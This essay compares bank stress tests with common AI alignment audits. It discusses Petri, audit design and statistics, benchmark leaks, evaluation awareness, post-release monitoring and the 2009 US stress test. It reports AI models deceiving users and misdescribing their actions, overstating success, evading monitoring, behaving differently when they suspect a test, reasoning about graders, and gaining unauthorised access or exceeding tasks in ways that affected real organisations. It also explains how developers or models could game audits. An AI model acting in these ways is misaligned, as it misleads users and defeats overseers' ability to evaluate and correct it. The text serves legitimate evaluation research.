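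The exchange brought in scenarios that neither company would have used alone. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing and self-preservation among the behaviours that Anthropic examined. OpenAI said the less conventional scenarios helped show whether its models behaved well outside the areas it usually tests. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that companies should compare notes because there are too many ways to design such scenarios for one team to explore. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests also found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4. A company has little reason to invent a result that favours its rival, so such a finding deserves more trust than one that favours its own product.

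### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, a free program for alignment audits, in October 2025. It pairs an auditor model with a judge model, as Anthropic's saboteur experiment did. The auditor model starts from a short description of the scenario, called a seed instruction. A hypothetical seed instruction might tell the auditor to play the manager of a small charity, give the tested model access to the accounts, and let that model discover late in the conversation that the director has been paying a relative. The auditor then improvises the emails, the account entries and the manager's replies.

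Two models that get the same seed do not get quite the same test. In a bank stress test, unemployment reaches 10 per cent whatever a bank does. In Petri, if one model asks the manager about the payments and another says nothing, the auditor model responds differently to each. A fixed script would avoid this, but the manager's replies would soon stop making sense. Anthropic found that vague seeds led the auditor model to invent implausible details, and it improved many seeds by adding concrete background. This also makes the test more similar across models.

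Petri's first comparison covered 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the next version of the tool, which has 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran every seed once on every tested model, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored every transcript from 0 to 1 on each kind of behaviour. That makes 1,086 scores per tested model for each behaviour, but they contain much less information than scores from 1,086 separate conversations, because three judges scored each transcript and each seed produced two transcripts.

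Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, with similar results. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that the model often acted on its own initiative and then misdescribed what it had done when the user asked. The newer models were generally better than the ones they replaced.

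Anthropic wrote the seeds, and its own model shared first place. Using judges from three companies guards against a judge favouring its maker's models, but the scenarios may still reflect what Anthropic already worries about and trains against. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor model and the tested model separately, and connects to Bloom, Anthropic's tool for examining a single chosen behaviour in depth.

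Another addition, Dish, tests a model inside the software that customers use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it works with the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and keeps each product's real instructions and tools. In an ordinary Petri audit, the auditor model controls the instructions and tools, so it can make them identical for every model. Dish's results describe the product better, but they make it harder to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the model.

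In version 3.0.3 of Petri, Meridian Labs also added an option to insert extra instructions into the judge model's prompt. This is useful for research, but it means two developers could both truthfully say they used Petri even though they scored their models by different standards. A common audit would need its own version of the European Banking Authority's methodological note to fix the seeds, software version, number of runs, judge's instructions, and whether the tested model may reason before it answers.

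### Government institutes and outside auditors

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test advanced models, could write such a document. In late 2024, the UK institute and the US centre's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those tests mostly measured skills, such as hacking and biology, and compared each model with earlier ones. The UK institute has since used Petri in its research. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI suggested that standard testing software would make the next exchange easier, and named the two bodies among the organisations best placed to help.

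Outside testing has otherwise varied from one model to the next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites, among others, a pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR and an external evaluation of how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Both may be good, but readers can't use them to compare the two models.

Brundage and colleagues explain part of the reason. When developers give outsiders access to private information, they usually do so under individual contracts that the public cannot see, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when, and what they publish. Among other remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

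Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. They recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies, and requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

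An assurance level measures how much confidence an audit score deserves. Suppose two developers' models both score 0.1 on the same 181 scenarios. One developer gave an outside auditor the exact model it was about to sell, while the other ran the audit itself and sent in a spreadsheet. The second score deserves much less confidence, but a table of scores alone would show the two as equal, so a common audit should publish the assurance level next to the score.

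AI audit results also go out of date faster than bank stress test results. A European bank's stress test has to last about two years, but the bank's loan book changes gradually over that time. A developer can change a model's standing instructions in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

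### Three ways to divide the work

If AI supervisors copied the Federal Reserve, an outside auditor would write the scenarios, run them on every developer's model and score all the transcripts with the same judge. This would give the most comparable results, but the auditor would need access to each model before release, including its reasoning and the instructions it will be deployed with. A bank can send the Federal Reserve a file of its loans, but a developer is unlikely to hand over a valuable model, so the auditor would probably have to send the scenarios to the developer's computers. The developer could then read held-out scenarios as they arrived, unless the contract or the software prevented it.

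Human review may cost an auditor more than computing. Suppose an audit has 181 scenarios, each run 500 times, and each conversation costs $1, including the auditor model and the judge. The 90,500 conversations would cost about $90,000. If the judge flags 2 per cent of them and a person takes 15 minutes to read each flagged transcript, the reading would take about 450 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's work. An auditor that tests ten developers several times a year would need a sizeable staff, or would have to rely on the judge's verdicts without having people check them.

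Under the European design, each developer would run the common scenarios on its own computers by a fixed method and submit the transcripts, and a checker would challenge the results. The developers would pay for the runs. The checker would need all developers' transcripts but might not need access to the unreleased models. The design depends on developers submitting all their runs, and the ECB's corrections to banks' figures in 2025 are a reason to be cautious about relying on this.

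Spot checks could easily miss underreported misbehaviour. Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaved in 2 per cent of runs when the true figure is 4 per cent. If the checker repeats 100 runs, it will see two or fewer cases of misbehaviour nearly a quarter of the time, a result consistent with the reported rate. With behaviour this rare, the checker would have to repeat a large part of the audit. It would do better to rescore the developer's transcripts with its own judge and count the worse of the two scores, a one-way rule like the EBA's limits. This would still not detect bad runs that the developer had discarded.

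Following British practice, common audits could combine a fixed core of scenarios, used to compare everyone's results, with exploratory scenarios that change each time. The core could follow either of the other designs. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, recommends running supervisors' tests and banks' own tests at the same time, and thinks supervisors should make more use of exploratory scenarios and reverse stress tests.

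A reverse audit would start from a bad outcome, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it, and search for a plausible situation in which the model does this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that reverse stress testing matters when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, and that this is usually the case with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. As with the ECB's reverse test, the results would not rank developers. But if auditors found such a situation for one company's model, they could add it to the next core test for every company's model.

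Changing the core also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Suppose a model averages 0.10 on 111 old scenarios and 0.30 on 70 new, harder ones. Its combined score is 0.18, and a reader who saw only the totals of 0.10 and 0.18 would think it had got much worse. The auditor would need to report the old scenarios separately or run last year's models on the new ones, which works only if developers keep those models available.

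| | Outside auditor runs everything | Developers run a fixed method, under challenge | Fixed core plus exploratory scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest bank test** | Federal Reserve's annual test | EU-wide test | Bank of England's regular test and its exploratory exercises |
| **Access needed** | The unreleased model, with its reasoning, instructions and tools | All transcripts and settings from every developer | As for whichever design the core uses, plus time to probe each model freely |
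| **Main cost** | Staff to read transcripts, and secure facilities | Developers' computing, and the checker's second scoring | New scenarios every round, and repeat tests of older models |
| **What others must trust** | The auditor's judge model and its secrecy | That developers submitted every run, from the model they will sell | That the auditor keeps the core stable and reports exploratory findings honestly |

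The first design relies heavily on one judge. If that judge misses a certain kind of deception, it will miss it in every model, which is a form of model monoculture. Several judges from different companies, as in Petri 2.0, reduce this risk, although judges trained on similar text may miss some of the same things.

### One scenario, two developers

Even a simple comparison under a common scenario takes some work to interpret. In an invented audit, a model keeps a small firm's accounts. It finds that its mistake last month cost a client $4,000, and it must write the monthly report. The judge flags the transcript if the report hides the mistake. Developers A and B each run the scenario 500 times.

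| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged transcripts | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged share | 2% | 4% |
| 95% interval | 1.1% to 3.6% | 2.6% to 6.1% |

A newspaper would report that B's model is twice as dishonest. The 95 per cent interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, and the two intervals overlap between 2.6 and 3.6 per cent. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself:

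standard error of the gap = √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.08 percentage points

95% interval for the gap = 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.08 ≈ −0.1 to 4.1 points

The data are just about consistent with no difference between the models. If both hid the mistake 3 per cent of the time, a gap at least this large would appear in about 8 per cent of such audits. In an audit with 181 scenarios, that would happen by chance in about 14. So the result is a reason to run the scenario again rather than publish a ranking. If each developer ran it 2,000 times and the shares stayed the same, the intervals would be 1.5 to 2.7 per cent and 3.2 to 5.0 per cent, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

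Even after more runs, A's model might appear more honest only because A sells it with a standing instruction to tell clients about errors, while B leaves that to its customers. An auditor could check this by running both models twice, once with common instructions and tools and once with each developer's own.

| Flagged transcripts out of 500 | Common instructions and tools | Developer's own instructions and tools |
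|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 19 | 10 |
| Developer B's model | 21 | 20 |

With these figures, the two models behave almost identically under common conditions, and A's advantage probably comes from its instructions. The right-hand column matters to a firm buying A's finished bookkeeping product, while the left-hand column matters to a software company planning to build its own product on one of the models. A common audit that published only one column would mislead some of its readers.

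The judge's errors can also create the gap. Suppose each model hides the mistake in 10 of its 500 reports, and the judge catches all of them. Model B writes long, hedged reports, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones as concealment. That adds about 10 false alarms to B's total, which accounts for the whole difference. Running the scenario 2,000 times would not correct this error and would make the wrong result look more certain.

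Reading the 30 flagged transcripts would expose this in a day. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a chance to correct factual errors before an auditor reaches its conclusions, and B would certainly use it to get its false alarms removed. Neither developer would point out dishonest reports that the judge had missed, so corrections would only lower the count of dishonest reports, which is the kind of ratchet Barr fears in the American bank test. The auditor would have to look for the missed reports itself, and that is slow. If the judge had missed five dishonest reports among A's 490 unflagged ones, a person who read 50 of the 490 at random would have a 58 per cent chance of finding none.

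## Can AI developers, or the models themselves, game a known audit?

An unsafe AI model can score well on a common audit if its developer trained it on the scenarios, if the scenarios accidentally ended up in its training data, or if it recognises the audit and behaves better there than elsewhere. Banks also deliberately prepare for their stress tests, and they can drift unintentionally towards whatever scores well in a supervisor's model, but banking has no counterpart to an AI model recognising the test.

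### Training on the test

A bank usually has to change its real holdings to game a stress test. The hypothetical bank that exploited the mispriced loans had to buy $50 billion of them, and it would still own them when the recession came. By contrast, an AI developer can change how its model responds to a few hundred known prompts with a little extra training.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how few copied test questions it takes to raise a model's scores. A small open model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of every benchmark question, the average was 53.3 per cent. With 1.2 million clean examples, it was 61.2 per cent. Fewer than 4,000 copied questions therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using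 80 times as much clean data.

A developer can game a known test without having the actual questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates "benchleaking", in which test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer aims its training at a benchmark, for instance by using made-up questions of the same kind. Small changes to a test can expose both. MaxxBench, a set of 89 programming tasks, alters the requirements or starting code of tasks from an older benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8 per cent of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5 per cent at the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Some of each drop may only be because the altered tasks are harder. To measure how much, the researchers would need to test a model that had never been exposed to the originals.

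These are capability tests, which have right answers. Evidence about developers training against alignment audits is much thinner, and it is harder to say what would count as cheating. In the invented bookkeeping audit, a model has to admit its own mistake. After a bad result, developer B trains the model on thousands of similar reports that admit mistakes, and the flagged share falls from 4 per cent to zero. If the model now also admits its mistakes in tax returns and legal letters, B has fixed the fault, which is what an audit is for. If it still hides 4 per cent of them there, B has trained it to pass the test without fixing the fault, perhaps unknowingly. An auditor can distinguish the two cases only by using scenarios that B did not use in training.

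Behaviour that a model learns in some training tasks can appear in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that showed the model a login screen, gave it no password and accidentally rewarded guessing one. In a separate evaluation without that flaw, the model tried to guess a password in every run. Every other Claude model on sale did the same, so the faulty tasks in this one training run may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future runs and added new ones that discourage such behaviour. A common audit that included login screens would have to determine whether the new training had changed the model's behaviour generally or only at login screens.

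Anthropic says its audit shares no tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training, except for overlaps marked in the card. An outside auditor could confirm this only by inspecting the training data, which developers are especially reluctant to show.

A developer could also train against the judge model by rewarding whatever the judge approves. The model could then learn to please a grader instead of behaving well. Anthropic looks for early signs of this by counting training episodes in which the model's written reasoning mentions a grader that nobody had told it about. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, most of the long coding tasks contained such reasoning. In alignment-related tasks, the share was about 5 per cent at the end of training. Anthropic does not think the model was exploiting the grader in most of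 these cases, but it worries more about the alignment-related tasks than the coding tasks, because a model that thinks about its alignment grader could undermine the company's oversight.

### Leaks nobody intended

The clearest evidence of leaked tests comes from base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four Chinese base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to produce more questions from the same test, in the right order and with the correct answers, though the prompt contained none of them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also copied a spelling mistake. The paper counted an item as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched.

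| Base model | HumanEval (programming) leaked | OpenBookQA (science) leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items without the leak, but the strict matching rule misses anything the model learned in paraphrase.

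None of this shows whether Baidu trained on the tests deliberately, since a company that collects text from the whole web can pick them up unknowingly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly new benchmarks spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can get into training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one. Deleting the exact questions still leaves paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions of them, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out.

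Hidden parts of a test can leak too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents computing tasks and checks their work with tests they cannot see. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without mentioning vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving 63 tasks in the ordinary way, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge did the counting, so the figures are approximate. In an earlier study by other researchers, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict it. In an alignment audit, the equivalent would be a model that follows its memory of the scenario instead of the situation in front of it.

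The scenarios in an alignment audit can leak, along with accounts of how earlier models behaved in them, even though there is no answer key to memorise. Anthropic used to report results on three families of extreme scenarios, which tempted a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), the company declined to publish full results because the model had often remarked in all three that it was being tested. Anthropic attributed this partly to the suite's design, which consisted of many similar variants of three core stories. It is unclear whether the model had read about the stories or found them outlandish.

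### Models that notice

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each company's newest model scored highest, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 across Anthropic's models and from 0.78 to 0.83 across OpenAI's.

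These figures measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. They also depend on the transcripts used. Every judge rated transcripts of real work by Claude models as more realistic than those by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

Models sometimes consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in scheming tests, and an Anthropic finding that the rate of such remarks by Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training.

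Counting models' remarks about being tested underestimates the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and whether the probe detected a test was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned one. The real prompts came from chat logs and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the probe may partly have been responding to differences in style.

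Heidari and colleagues also note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI measure evaluation awareness differently in their system cards, so readers cannot use the cards to rank the companies' models. Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable, a problem that has never forced bank supervisors to abandon a result.

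How often a model notices that it is being tested matters less for an audit than whether noticing changes its behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests far more than earlier models, with modest effects on what it did. More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of the size or direction of the effect.

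Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Anthropic analyzed Mythos 5.1's internal states and found cases in which the model silently treated a scenario as a test and behaved well, and others in which it took an action it had no permission to take because it thought the environment was fake. An audit full of the second kind of case would make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use.

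*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the figures cover a single scenario. The added sentence may also have indicated what the tester wanted. Still, if the result holds more widely, a developer could publish a much better audit score for a new model with little improvement in how it behaves in deployment.

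A model's belief that it is being tested can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

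Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. An audit score alone would look the same in either case.

### Keeping scenarios secret

Held-out scenarios work against deliberate training and accidental leaks for as long as they stay secret, but not against recognition.

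Secret scenarios are also hard to combine with a common test, because developers release models on different dates. If an auditor gives the same secret set to developer A in March and developer B in June, the comparison is fair, but A's computers will have handled the scenarios in March, and A's next model, trained in May, could have learned from them. The auditor could instead test every developer's current model in the same week and then retire the set, much as supervisors test all banks on one balance-sheet date. But a model released a week later would reach the public before its first common audit, unless the auditor tested it on different scenarios, and those results would not be comparable.

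Retiring scenarios uses them up quickly. An auditor that replaced a set of 181 scenarios, the size of Petri's, every quarter would need 724 a year. At that rate, Anthropic's list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, largely written by hand, would last just under three years.

Developers can also fairly complain that they cannot contest a test they have not seen. A scenario may be ambiguous, or its instructions may make the honest answer look like disobedience, and the developer could have pointed this out beforehand. Morgan Stanley had a similar difficulty when it challenged its capital buffer without access to the Federal Reserve's equations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from gaming and also to hear companies' corrections. Auditors can do both by showing the developer its model's transcripts after scoring and before publication. But every appeal reveals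 the scenarios it concerns, so an auditor that allows appeals has to keep writing new scenarios.

### Writing new variants each time

An auditor could have an AI model write new variants of each scenario for every audit, changing the firm, the people and the details. This is cheaper than writing new scenarios by hand, and MaxxBench suggests that altered tasks can expose a model that has learned a particular test. But Haiku 4.5 recognised both the three extreme stories in Anthropic's old suite and variants of them, so changing names and places is not enough if the plot stays the same.

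Fresh variants also make developers harder to compare, because some variants will be more tempting than others. Suppose a model's rate of misbehaviour varies across variants with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the auditor draws 50 variants for developer A and a different 50 for developer B.

standard error of the gap = 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 percentage points

Two equally safe models would then differ by more than 2 points in about a third of audits, purely because they were tested on different variants. Using 200 variants for each would halve the error but quadruple the cost of testing. Giving both developers the same 50 would remove most of the error, but the auditor would again have to keep them secret until both had finished.

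### Making the test look real

If models behave differently in tests, auditors can try to make tests harder to spot. Some sessions in Anthropic's audit run on real but isolated computers with copies of the company's own code, and a few continue from recorded sessions of internal work. Anthropic still lists realism first among the audit's possible blind spots. Flaws in the simulated computer can reveal that a session is a test, and a session recorded with one model is unfamiliar to another. The audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks and of models working in groups, and most of it is in English.

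Li and colleagues designed their method to help auditors measure how easily models detect each benchmark. An auditor could use it to find and rewrite the most obvious scenarios. But dropping every scenario that models can spot would be a mistake. Extreme situations look like tests because they are rare in life, and many people want to know how a model behaves in them.

Realistic tests can also have real consequences. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice in cybersecurity tests at the time, and people outside the test were affected. The institute no longer gives internet access by default. Bank supervisors can make a stress test as severe as they like because it doesn't change anyone's actual mortgage.

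### Looking inside the model

A model's output often doesn't show whether the model has recognized a test, so auditors can examine its internal states instead. Anthropic used a tool that turns Mythos 5.1's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In one scenario, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become very dependent on it, and it handled this well, repeatedly pointing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's output described the conversation as a synthetic exercise that someone was scoring.

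Such readings show how often a model suspects a test, but not how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. A model might recognise 40 per cent of the scenarios as tests and misbehave in 1 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, for an overall rate of 3.4 per cent. If recognition causes the difference, the model would misbehave about 5 per cent of the time in similar situations in real use. But if it mainly recognises crude scenarios, in which it would have behaved well anyway, 3.4 per cent is the right figure.

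An auditor could test whether recognising an audit makes a model behave better by weakening its internal signal for "this is a test" and running the recognised scenarios again. If misbehaviour rose, say from 1 to 5 per cent, recognition was the cause of the lower rate. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by adjusting such signals. The technique is crude, though. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened or weakened the signal too much, one of their models returned empty answers.

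An outside auditor needs access to the model's internals, not just its answers, and a developer may be reluctant to expose them. The readings also came from one company's tool, used on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rather than the model Anthropic released. Developers with different tools could not sensibly compare their percentages, so a common audit would need a common tool, or an auditor who could use its own on every model.

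### Watching models at work

Monitoring after release doesn't depend on fooling the model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang 2026), a study from the AI research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. The Transluce and Anthropic rates are not comparable, because a session contains many completions and the two monitors used different definitions. A common audit would therefore need to standardise this measurement as well.

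Monitoring can find behaviour too rare for any audit. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. An audit of 4,100 sessions, the size of Anthropic's, would miss it about two-thirds of the time:

(1 − 1/10,000)^4,100 ≈ 0.66

In a million sessions at work, it would happen about 100 times.

Monitoring would also let AI auditors check their results against what actually happens, which bank supervisors can seldom do. Because people use AI models every day, an auditor could within weeks compare the rate of misbehavior in its scenarios with the rate in real use. A large gap would suggest gaming or poor scenarios, and the auditor could then investigate which.

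The drawbacks are that the search is laborious and finds harm only after it has happened. Anthropic initially looked for cybersecurity incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It later found a fourth, from seven months earlier, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. All of these transcripts came from the company's own testing and training. Reading customers' conversations on the same scale would raise privacy questions that do not arise with bank loan files, which supervisors already have a legal right to see.

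### What outsiders find in public tests

Secrecy would have prevented much of the research in this section. Anyone could check ERNIE for leaked tests because the tests and the base model were public. MaxxBench uses altered versions of older programming tasks, which its creators could make because they could read the originals. peralice mentions a Terminal-Bench task whose public flaws let a model get a good result without doing the work properly. If a secret audit had a fault like that, the developers being tested would have the best chance of noticing it, and the least reason to report it if it raised their scores.

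Once banks could read the Federal Reserve's models, they had little reason to report errors in their own favour. Public AI tests, however, are also checked by outside researchers. Those who exposed leaked answers had no high scores of their own to protect, and the errors they found had inflated developers' scores. If a common audit used public scenarios, people could therefore report errors that helped developers as well as errors that hurt them, provided independent researchers still had the money and access to do the work.

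Developers have tried to make up for the lack of outside readers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of Mythos 5.1's alignment assessment. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots left out some that staff knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to catch with any feasible number of tests. The exchange is informative, but a reviewer built by the company is a weak substitute for an independent one.

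Publishing retired scenarios works as a compromise for banks, but it may be riskier with AI models. Heidari and colleagues found that two base models could distinguish tests from real conversations before any training as assistants, which suggests they learned the difference from ordinary text. Each retired scenario published on the web gives later models another example of what an audit looks like.

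Developers could reduce this effect by leaving retired scenarios out of their training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a post about a web-search benchmark whose answers had leaked online, includes a canary string. Developers can search for this unique piece of text to exclude the page from their training data. This works only if every developer searches for the string and people who copy the scenarios copy the string too.

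## What gives a bank stress test its authority, and does an alignment audit have it?

Even an audit that no developer or model could game would be of little use if nobody acted on the results. Investors and banks acted on the American stress test of 2009 within days. They trusted the European tests of 2010 and 2011 much less, although those tests assumed a sharper slowdown in growth.

### The American test of 2009

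In early 2009 many investors expected the US government to nationalise several of the largest banks. According to Dudley (2011), in *U.S. Experience with Bank Stress Tests*, the banks had not protected themselves by raising capital because selling new shares might have signalled weakness and would have made the existing owners share any recovery with the new ones. So each bank waited, which made a collapse more likely for all of them. Dudley, who then headed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, saw the stress test as a way to solve this collective problem.

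Regulators announced the test on 10 February and published the results on 7 May. Bernanke (2009), then the Federal Reserve's chairman, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that more than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks on it, with access to data and managers that only bank supervisors have. The 19 banks sent in their own estimates of losses and income, which the staff challenged, adjusted and checked against common models. Dudley says every bank would have claimed to be above average if the regulators had simply used the banks' first estimates.

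The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 firms could lose about $600 billion over two years. Each firm had to be able to end 2010 with Tier 1 capital of at least 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets and common equity of at least 4 per cent. Ten fell short, nearly all of them on common equity, by a total of $185 billion. They had already covered about $110 billion of that since the end of 2008 through asset sales, share conversions and better earnings than the test assumed, which left the widely reported shortfall of $75 billion.

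The regulators stated each shortfall in dollars, not as a ratio. Suppose a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets would end the scenario with $15 billion of common equity, or 3 per cent. It could reach 4 per cent by raising $5 billion, or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to $375 billion. Cutting assets would have meant calling in loans during a recession, and Dudley says the regulators used a dollar figure to prevent that.

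The ten banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. In November the Dallas Fed (2009) reported that they had added more than $77 billion of common equity.

### Why the backstop let regulators publish bad news

A supervisor who announces that a bank is short of capital may cause a run that destroys it. A supervisor with no way to rescue the bank is therefore tempted to soften the result. Investors know this, so they doubt good results too.

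Suppose ten of 19 banks are weak, and a nervous supervisor passes half of the weak ones. Fourteen banks pass, five of them weak, so each pass has a 36 per cent chance of being wrong. If the supervisor can safely fail all ten, investors can trust the nine passes.

In 2009 the Treasury had promised to buy convertible preferred shares, which could turn into common equity, from any tested bank that could not raise enough capital privately. Dudley recalls that officials still feared the banks would need more than investors and the Treasury together could supply, but decided against making the test easier to prevent this shortfall. Publishing each bank's results had no precedent, and Dudley calls the decision to do it difficult and close.

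The market reacted well to the results. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, a comparison of tests in several countries, reports that an index of US financial shares fell by 14 per cent in the 160 days before the results and rose by 19 per cent in the 160 days after. Bridgewater, an investment firm that had said the banks needed considerably more capital, published a note headlined "We Agree" the day after the results.

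An index can rise for many reasons, so *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) looked at the days around each announcement. The weaker banks' shares had fallen relative to the others before the government announced any test, so investors had already worked out which banks were weak. In late February the Treasury published the terms of its support, and Bernanke told Congress that regulators would not use the results as a basis for nationalising banks. The weaker banks' shares then rose relative to the others. They rose again in May, on the news that these banks were short of capital.

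Morgan and two colleagues at the New York Fed were surprised by the second rise, and found that it depended on what investors had expected. They used each bank's February gain to measure the shortfall investors already feared, because the promise of support mattered only to banks likely to need it. After allowing for the expected shortfall, they found that banks with larger announced shortfalls did worse. Investors therefore learned something new from the results, mainly about the size of the shortfalls. But the February rise came ten weeks before the results, so some of the relief came from the promise of support alone.

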